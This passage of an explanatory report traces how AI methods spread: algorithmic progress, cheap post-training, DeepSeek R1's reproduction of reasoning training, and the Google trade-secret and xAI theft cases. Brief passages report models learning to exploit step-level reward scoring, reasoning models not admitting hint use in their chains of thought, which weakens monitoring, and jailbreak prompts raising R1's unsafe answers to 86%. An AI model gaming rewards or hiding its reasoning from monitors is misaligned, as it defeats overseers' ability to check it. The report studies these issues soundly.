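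The value of stolen methods depends on what the rival's researchers do next. If they use the methods but make no further discoveries until the rest of their research catches up, the advantage disappears after a year. If they build on the methods and keep improving at their usual pace, they stay a year ahead of where they would have been, and every later model benefits. RAND has this second case in mind when it values certain insights above any single model. The actual benefit is probably somewhere between the two, because knowing a technique saves the work of finding it but does not supply the experience that led to it. An informant would keep the part of the gap due to methods closed for as long as they kept reporting new ones.

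The middle column also overstates the stolen model's advantage, because nobody has to rely on their own best model. The leading open models trail by about four months on general tests, which is a factor of 2.2 at tenfold growth a year. For most purposes, the thief is therefore about twice as well off as someone who downloads an open model for free, not 300 times. A factor of 2.2 can still matter a great deal if it carries a model past some threshold, as may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview and hacking.

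Algorithmic progress also erodes a company's advantage without any theft. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that only the largest companies can afford to train. If the compute needed to produce that ability falls threefold a year, someone with a hundredth of their compute can train a model with the same ability after a little over four years. At a tenfold annual fall, this takes two years, and at Scher's highest rate about 13 months. A leak of the company's methods lets others do so earlier, by roughly the time the company would otherwise have kept them secret.

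According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that regulate only very large training runs have to keep lowering the size threshold, and their rules stop working if a dangerous model can ever be trained on a small, unmonitored cluster. How soon that might happen is very uncertain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that large training runs also require talented researchers, and that better methods do not automatically supply them.

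### Methods that work best on large computers

The worked example gives everyone the same benefit from a leaked method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether that is realistic.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small transformer and removed its modern improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. They also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap. After adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested, they reached a total of about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

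They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, this advantage was 352-fold for an early transformer. Switching to smaller models trained on more data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

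The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend lines to more than 100,000 times the compute used in their largest LSTM experiment, and LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. When the researchers varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25%, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. The experiments covered nothing invented after 2023.

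If the pattern holds for newer methods, a leak helps a state or a large company much more than a small group. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, written in this section's notation as E = C × min(A, C), where "min" means the smaller of the two. Better methods then help a developer only as far as it has the compute to exploit them. Suppose a leak raises A from 10 to 30. A rival with 100 units of compute goes from 1,000 to 3,000 units of effective compute, while a group with 10 units of compute stays at 100.

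Results from large-scale tests are also valuable secrets because small tests can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some ideas may also do poorly in small tests and succeed at scale. A company that has run the large tests knows which ideas work, and its list of successes and failures could save a well-equipped rival months of expensive experiments. It would not save a small group that work, since the group would not be running experiments of that size.

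Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering, by contrast, helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. They did not test this on large models. If they are right, a leaked method for cleaning training text would be more useful to a small laboratory than a leaked network design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may also have favoured methods that suit large computers simply because they had large computers. A group with few chips and a strong reason to economise might find different methods.

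### How much of the progress is secret

These estimates measure the progress of the whole field, and much of that progress could not leak because it was already public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain it measures to two changes, both described in published papers. A company can also get more out of the transformer every year by buying more chips, without discovering anything. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Assuming that a company with a year's lead has methods three times better may therefore greatly overstate what a thief could take.

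*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) came closest to separating developers' private progress from shared progress. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, it related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress increased compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Differences between developers were often larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

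At the frontier, the developer mattered much less. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best-scoring model at the end of the period, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2, the best-scoring model at the start. That increase was enough by itself to explain the whole improvement in score. On the logarithmic scale that Mertens and colleagues used, the company-specific part contributed about a tenth as much as compute. This supports the worked example, in which methods close a small share of the gap when compute differs enormously.

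The study by Mertens and colleagues is weak evidence about the leading companies' secrets, however. Its regression results imply that OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly ten and nine times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that neither figure is reliably different from no advantage. The compute figures for many closed models are also outsiders' guesses. The term "secret sauce" is loose, because what the study measured includes good datasets, stronger models used as teachers, and skilled engineering. The calculation also counts a trick that every company discovers and keeps secret as shared progress, and a published technique that only one company uses as that company's secret.

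They also left out reasoning models, since nobody had published how much compute those models use while answering. This omission matters because reasoning was probably the most valuable unpublished method of 2024, and DeepSeek reproduced it within months.

### Cheap improvements to models anyone can download

Most of the figures so far concern pretraining, which small groups cannot afford. Post-training and prompting cost much less. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews such methods and estimates how much training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without them. For most methods, the developer would have needed more than five times as much, and for some, more than 20 times. Any extra training the methods required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training,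 and sometimes less than 0.01%.

Some methods need little or no training. Asking a model to work through a problem step by step was worth more than nine times the training compute on many tests, although it made each answer about ten times as expensive. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was worth more than 20 times the compute on some tests, for about 0.1% of the training cost. Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers was worth more than 26 times the compute on a mathematics test, but it made running the model 200 times as expensive. A criminal with one important question could afford that, even though a business with millions of customers could not.

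These gains do not apply to every task. Training a model on human preferences improved instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it did not help on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, did not have high confidence in any single figure, and could not estimate the combined gain from these methods. Ho cites a later estimate that reasoning training is worth roughly ten times the compute on science and mathematics tests. There is still no reliable yearly rate of progress for post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses.

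Many of these methods work only on large models, but a small group can now apply them to large open-weight models. On the right task, a method worth five times the training compute more than makes up for the factor of 2.2 by which the best open-weight models trail the frontier. A cheap post-training method could easily be worth more to such a group than the leading developer's entire pretraining recipe. Reinforcement learning on the scale that Moonshot used for Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be too expensive for the group.

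It is harder to say how much more dangerous such a method would make a model. Nearly all these estimates come from tests of text prediction, general knowledge, mathematics or ordinary programming, and none measures how much a method adds to a model's ability to attack a network or make a pathogen. A gain in a general score could understate the danger if the method teaches a model to persist through a long attack, or overstate it if the method only improves the model's algebra. The nearest thing to a measurement is the jump in Kimi K3's hacking score after Moonshot's further post-training. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers leave a margin of safety by applying protections before a model reaches a dangerous level, to allow for improvements that other people may add later.

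## Published methods: how reasoning models spread from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024, OpenAI was keeping its method for training reasoning models secret, but by January 2025 DeepSeek had published a recipe for training them. The spread of reasoning training is more clearly documented in public than that of any other valuable training method, and it involved no known theft.

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that scores rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. The announcement also included several sample chains of thought, the working that such a model writes out before its answer, but left out the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems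 and the amount of compute.

OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of each chain of thought. It listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full text. For safety, it also wanted to monitor the chains for signs that the model was manipulating users. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model on what was acceptable to write in the chains, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text.

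The Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, without explaining how it worked. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released R1 with weights that anyone could download and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describing the training. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement.

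### The recipe

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. It first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by repeating five steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. Score each answer by a fixed rule. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. A further reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its final answer.
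4. Compare each answer's score with the average for the 16.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the above-average answers and less likely to write the others.

The comparison in step 4 is a single formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. A_i is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer.

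Leaving aside the reward for layout, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. Training therefore pushes the model hard towards the few lines of reasoning that worked. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

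DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total, without showing it how to reason. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, because answers that included these steps were correct more often.

DeepSeek calls the algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and published it in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The standard alternative trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, the older algorithm did nearly as well after careful tuning.

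The formula was therefore a convenience, and the more valuable discovery was that a simple right-or-wrong rule is enough if a developer applies it at large scale to a strong pretrained model. Miles Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people can pass on an algorithmic secret in "a sentence or two", and this discovery is short enough to share that way.

DeepSeek also published its failures. It had tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but steps are hard to define and score, and a model tends to learn to exploit the scoring system. It had also tried tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, but text allows far too many continuations. Reinforcement learning alone had failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, before it worked on one with 32 billion. A rival who knew this could skip several expensive experiments.

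R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning again, with a small reward for keeping to one language. The next round of training used about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them on subjects such as writing that need little reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning included rewards for answers that people would prefer.

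All this took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or the many earlier experiments, and Brundage thinks the true total was far higher. But for a developer that already had an equally good base model, the published method added only about 5% to the cost of training.

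### What the training achieved

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The table compares the DeepSeek models with OpenAI's. V3 is a chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base model as R1 with ordinary post-training, so the difference between their scores roughly measures what reasoning training added.

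| Test | o1-preview | o1 | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 44.6% | 74.4% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1258 | 1673 | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |

OpenAI published the o1 figures in September 2024. The companies ran the tests under different conditions, so small differences mean little. Current models score far higher than all of these results. DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which came out after DeepSeek had trained the model. R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

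The gains were much smaller on tasks that DeepSeek had hardly used in reinforcement learning. On a test of repairing real software, V3 solved 42.0% of the tasks and R1 solved 49.2%. DeepSeek said it had not trained on these tasks at scale because they took too long to check.

Reasoning training works best where a computer can easily check the answer. A program can check whether an attack on a practice network succeeded, but it can't as easily check whether a laboratory procedure would work. Reasoning training should therefore spread hacking ability more readily than the practical skills needed to make a biological weapon, although better reasoning may still help with planning in both cases.

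### Rebuilding it from the paper

Within about a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for under $30. Their model, TinyZero, had about 3 billion weights and learned a single number puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstates this result, since TinyZero was nothing like a copy of R1. But it showed that the central idea worked for people who had only read about it.

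Useful mathematical ability took more computing power. Luo, Tan and colleagues, also at Berkeley, estimated that repeating DeepSeek's training directly would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 data-centre chips, even for a model with only 1.5 billion weights. They reduced this to 3,800 hours by starting from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and by raising the maximum length of the answers in stages. *DeepScaleR* (Luo, 2025) reports that the resulting model scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview. OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview was 44.6%, so it is fairer to call the two models level.

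*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is the best test of how much the paper alone conveyed. The researchers took Qwen2.5-32B, an open pretrained model that DeepSeek had used in one of its own experiments, and applied plain GRPO. They scored 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had scored 47%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and they set about finding their own:

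- The standard algorithm limits how much the probability of each piece of text can rise in one update. With the usual 20% limit, an unlikely word can go only from 1% to 1.2%, while a word that is already at 90% has all the room it needs. The model's answers soon became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept them varied.
- Questions that the model always got right or always got wrong taught it nothing, so the researchers filtered them out and drew others.
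- The original algorithm gave every answer equal weight, so each word in a long answer counted for less. They weighted by word instead.
- Answers that ran over the length limit received a flat penalty even when the reasoning was sound. A penalty that grew gradually was less disruptive.

Together these changes raised the score to 50%, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the lead over DeepSeek's 47% is one question. The paper came out on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* later revealed that DeepSeek had loosened the same probability limit much further, to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. Leaving such details out of the first version had slowed well-equipped outsiders by about two months.

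Many other groups used the published R1 model as a teacher, training their own models on reasoning it had written. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek withheld its training data and many of its settings. It describes eight collections of training examples that other groups assembled, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million. All eight contain reasoning written by R1, and most contain little else. These groups did not need reinforcement learning to get good results.

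| Project | Starting model | What it needed besides the paper | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | About 3 billion weights | A number puzzle and under $30 of compute | Not a general mathematics model |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights, already distilled from R1 | The distilled model and 3,800 chip-hours | 43.1% |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Four changes to the method and 17,000 problems | 50% |
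| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 selected examples, some written by R1 | 57.1% |
| Light-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | About 76,000 examples written by R1 | 73.0% |

DeepSeek had seen the same pattern. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead. For a small group, then, R1's weights were more useful than its method, because the weights supplied an unlimited number of worked answers. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects documented removing test questions from their training examples, which weakens the comparison.

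None of these projects rebuilt R1 at full size. DeepSeek's base model was free to download, but training R1-Zero had taken more than a week on 512 data-centre chips, and few people outside large companies and well-funded laboratories had access to that many.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning" and that reinforcement learning unlocks it. V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, so it could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

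The strongest evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both had hundreds of attempts. The training had mostly made the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

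Another 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*, found that training a mathematical Qwen model with random rewards raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Qwen had evidently picked up useful behaviors in pretraining that almost any reinforcement could bring out. Since so many of the R1 replications used Qwen, they may make R1's method look easier to apply than it is.

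By contrast, researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. Both results can be right, because a short run on familiar material probably draws out existing ability, while a long run can build new skills from old ones.

The distinction matters less for judging danger than it may seem. A model that finds a working attack once in 300 attempts is of little use to most people, but it becomes a serious tool if training raises that rate to one in two, even if the model had the knowledge all along. Published base models may also contain abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, as Kimi K3's later jump in hacking ability suggests.

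### Why DeepSeek needed only four months

Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had shown it could be done. Its graphs showed every competitor that more reinforcement learning would keep improving results, which made the experiments much less risky. The timing fits, since Alibaba released a reasoning model in late November 2024, Google released one in December, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. But the ingredients were older, including a 2022 method called STaR that trained models on their own successful reasoning. The burst of similar models just after o1 is consistent with o1 having set it off, but it would also be expected if base models had only just become good enough, and DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that this was part of the cause.

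Rivals could also learn OpenAI's general approach from the product and its announcement, but not much about how to carry it out. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on tree search or on scoring individual steps, which OpenAI had published on in 2023. DeepSeek tried both and abandoned them. Hiding the chains of thought and the training details therefore protected some information for a short time.

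There is good evidence that DeepSeek worked out much of the method independently. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1, and he had little reason to flatter a competitor. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 described a similarly simple approach, without tree search or step-by-step scoring. Moonshot could not have taken it from DeepSeek's R1 paper, which came out the same week.

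DeepSeek may even have seen the effect before o1's launch. The supplement to the *Nature* paper reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. DeepSeek chose this model because it could not have learned from o1's answers. One sentence in the supplement could equally mean that the experiment predates o1's launch or that only the Qwen model does.

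The remaining explanation is copying, and US officials have accused DeepSeek of training R1 on American models' outputs. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them deliberately. It told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It has not published the data that would settle the matter. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that replications suggested the recipe was good enough without such help. *DAPO*'s result supports his view, since its reinforcement learning marked answers with a rule and used no teacher model. This support is incomplete because *DAPO* started from a Qwen model, and Qwen's developers have not published their pretraining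 data either.

OpenAI's demonstration and years of public research are probably the main reasons reasoning models spread so quickly. Copied outputs might have saved DeepSeek some work, but its main result did not depend on them. If that is right, better security at OpenAI would have done little to lengthen its lead, because competitors needed to know that the approach worked, which the launch of o1 showed them, and did not need OpenAI's files. Methods that can't be detected in the product may stay secret much longer.

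### When publishing does more harm than good

OpenAI's secrecy kept the method among a handful of strong developers for about four months, until DeepSeek's paper made it public. The question of whether developers should publish such methods predates R1.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He worried that in the longer term, if everyone shared methods, the leading developer's lead would be too small for it to stop and deal with a safety problem without being overtaken. He therefore viewed openness about safety techniques more favourably than openness about how to build more capable systems.

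R1 supports the claim about small leads but complicates the remedy. OpenAI did not publish its method, and its lead shrank anyway. DeepSeek was behind when it published, so it gave away little that OpenAI lacked, and it gained recruits, reputation and free improvements from groups such as *DAPO*'s. A company that is behind has good reasons to publish what the leader would prefer to keep secret, and the leader cannot stop it.

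In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a more practical test in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they could apply it, and whether defenders could use the same publication to find and spread a remedy. Computer security researchers traditionally publish software flaws because companies can usually repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should not assume publication helps defenders as much in their field, since many harms from AI have no equivalent repair.

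By this test, publishing R1's method made little difference to large competitors, several of which already had something similar. It made more difference to universities, small companies and individuals, who might otherwise have waited months or years for it. Most of them could do little harm with it in January 2025, because R1 was not dangerously good at hacking by current standards and the cheap versions were weaker still. But people can apply the method to every better base model released later, and nobody can patch it. Defenders can use it too, though they still have to get their fixes to users in time.

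R1 also made rules that apply only to very large training runs less effective. Before o1 appeared, Edward Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warned that such rules would not cover cheap improvements to existing models. A post-training run that costs a twentieth as much as training the base model is one example.

### What the companies publish

The leading American developers had mostly stopped publishing their training methods before R1. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 without the data or a full training recipe. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress, although it publishes much of its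 safety research.

Google DeepMind was long the most open of the three. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had started requiring more approvals to publish and delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. That delay is longer than the time between o1 and R1. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules.

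Chinese developers have been much more open. A month after R1, DeepSeek released several of the programs it used to train and run its models efficiently, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3 in 2026. But DeepSeek never released the 800,000 examples it used for R1, and it disclosed some of its most useful settings only after others had found their own. This openness may not last, because a Chinese company that took the lead would have the same commercial reasons for secrecy as OpenAI.

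### What openness makes possible

In response to referees' comments, DeepSeek clarified what data it had used and how safe R1 was, information that closed developers rarely provide. In the published safety tests, R1's rate of unsafe answers rose from 25% to 86% when DeepSeek combined harmful requests with prompts designed to defeat safety training. An external filter cut this to 4%, but the downloadable weights do not include the filter. Tunstall argued that without this kind of disclosure, it is very hard to judge whether such systems are risky.

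R1's visible chains of thought were also useful to safety researchers, including those at competing companies. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used the hints admitted it in their reasoning. R1 did so 39% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, which is evidence against relying on chains of thought to catch a misbehaving model. Outsiders could not have run the same experiment on o1, since OpenAI showed them only summaries of its reasoning.

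Most of these benefits come from access to the model and honest test results, which a company could offer to selected researchers without publishing its training recipe. But some safety questions depend on the recipe. OpenAI's case for monitoring chains of thought holds only if training has not taught the model to make them look acceptable. Outsiders can judge that only if they know what the company rewarded. DeepSeek disclosed that it had rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, and that this made the text easier to read and the model slightly worse at programming. Anyone studying R1's reasoning can take that into account.

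## Employees who take knowledge with them: the Google theft case and xAI's lawsuits

OpenAI could not hide from its rivals that reasoning training worked. A company has a better chance of hiding how it links ten thousand chips into one machine, or which expensive experiments failed. But its engineers know these things and can take that knowledge to a new employer, which is one reason the specialists RAND consulted worried most about human sources.

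### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helps many graphics chips train AI models together, and his job gave him access to internal documents about Google's AI supercomputers.

Ding began copying the documents on 21 May 2022. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he took text or screenshots from Google's intranet, pasted them into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google account. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and continued until the spring of 2023. In total he took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

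In the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors sorted these secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of equipment:

- Google's own AI chips, called TPUs: the inner workings of the chip, the machines Google builds from it, and the software that shares work among thousands of them.
- Graphics chips (GPUs) that Google buys from another company: the machines and systems that hold and connect them, and the software that manages them.
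- A network card called a SmartNIC, which moves data quickly between computers: the design of one of its chip components, and its software.

The list concerns the computer used for training and includes no model weights or training recipe. Chips in a badly connected cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another, so a rival with this knowledge could get more useful computation from the chips it already had.

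Google missed Ding's copying for a year and a half. It logged employees' file transfers, but pasting text into Notes removed the author names and folder locations that its monitoring software looked for. In early December 2023, the company noticed some newer uploads, and an investigator spoke with Ding. He was in China at the time, while an intern was swiping Ding's badge at a Google office in California. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

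Later that month, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented a startup in Beijing. Google locked his laptop, searched its logs and found the older uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### A startup with three employees

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. In June 2022 a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. In early 2023 he and its chairman planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a computer for training language models. They pitched the idea to three well-known investment firms that April, and none invested. One firm told them they had left out many technical points and needed to explain the implementation in more depth.

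Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in new companies, accepted Zhisuan and took a 7% stake, for which its standard payment was $300,000.

In its marketing, Zhisuan claimed far more than it had built. One slide at the investors' event in November 2023 described Ding as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. A company document said Zhisuan needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. Prosecutors said that the product video in Ding's application showed Google's technology, and that he had invented a reference from a Google vice president who had never met him.

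Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute, and Ding told MiraclePlus that a state-owned company in Shanghai was willing to invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) on certain conditions. But nothing in the accounts of the trial suggests that Zhisuan built a working cluster, or that Ding gave the files to anyone. Prosecutors presented no evidence that he opened the files after uploading them, although he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023.

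### From fourteen convictions to seven

For each category of secret, Ding faced one charge of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it, and it carries a longer maximum sentence. Before the trial, when Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the foreign government doesn't have to have asked for the theft, Courthouse News reported.

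At the trial in San Francisco in January 2026, the two sides disagreed about how much the files were worth. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) summarises their closing arguments. Prosecutors relied on experts who said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years. The defence replied that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. It also argued that many were not secret, because more than 160,000 people at Google could open them and patents had already disclosed some of their contents. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

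On 29 January the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours. Officials called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

Chhabria later overturned half of that verdict. In June he upheld the seven theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The problem was that Ding had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023. Even that evidence, Chhabria wrote, merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)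 also quotes him as finding no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The theft counts alone carried up to ten years each.

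The US State Department took a harsher view of those around him, and on 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft. Officials made this decision, and no court has convicted any of the five. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) notice sets out the penalties for the MiraclePlus funds, which include freezing their property under US jurisdiction and banning most transactions with them. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

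Ding currently stands convicted of stealing trade secrets for his own benefit but acquitted of stealing them for China, and both sides are appealing. Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

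### xAI's suits against an engineer and against OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought two civil cases over knowledge more directly related to the models themselves. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its Grok models. xAI alleged that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and copied confidential files to a personal account shortly before resigning in July. It also alleged that he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying, and admitted taking material when the company confronted him. xAI said the information could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

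In early September, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor while xAI recovered its material. A judge can issue such an order quickly, on limited evidence, to prevent harm before the case is heard. Lin did not rule that Li had stolen trade secrets or that OpenAI had received them.

Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring away staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Besides Li, the complaint named another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who had allegedly sent source code from his work laptop to a personal device. It also described a former finance executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied the accusation and called the suit harassment.

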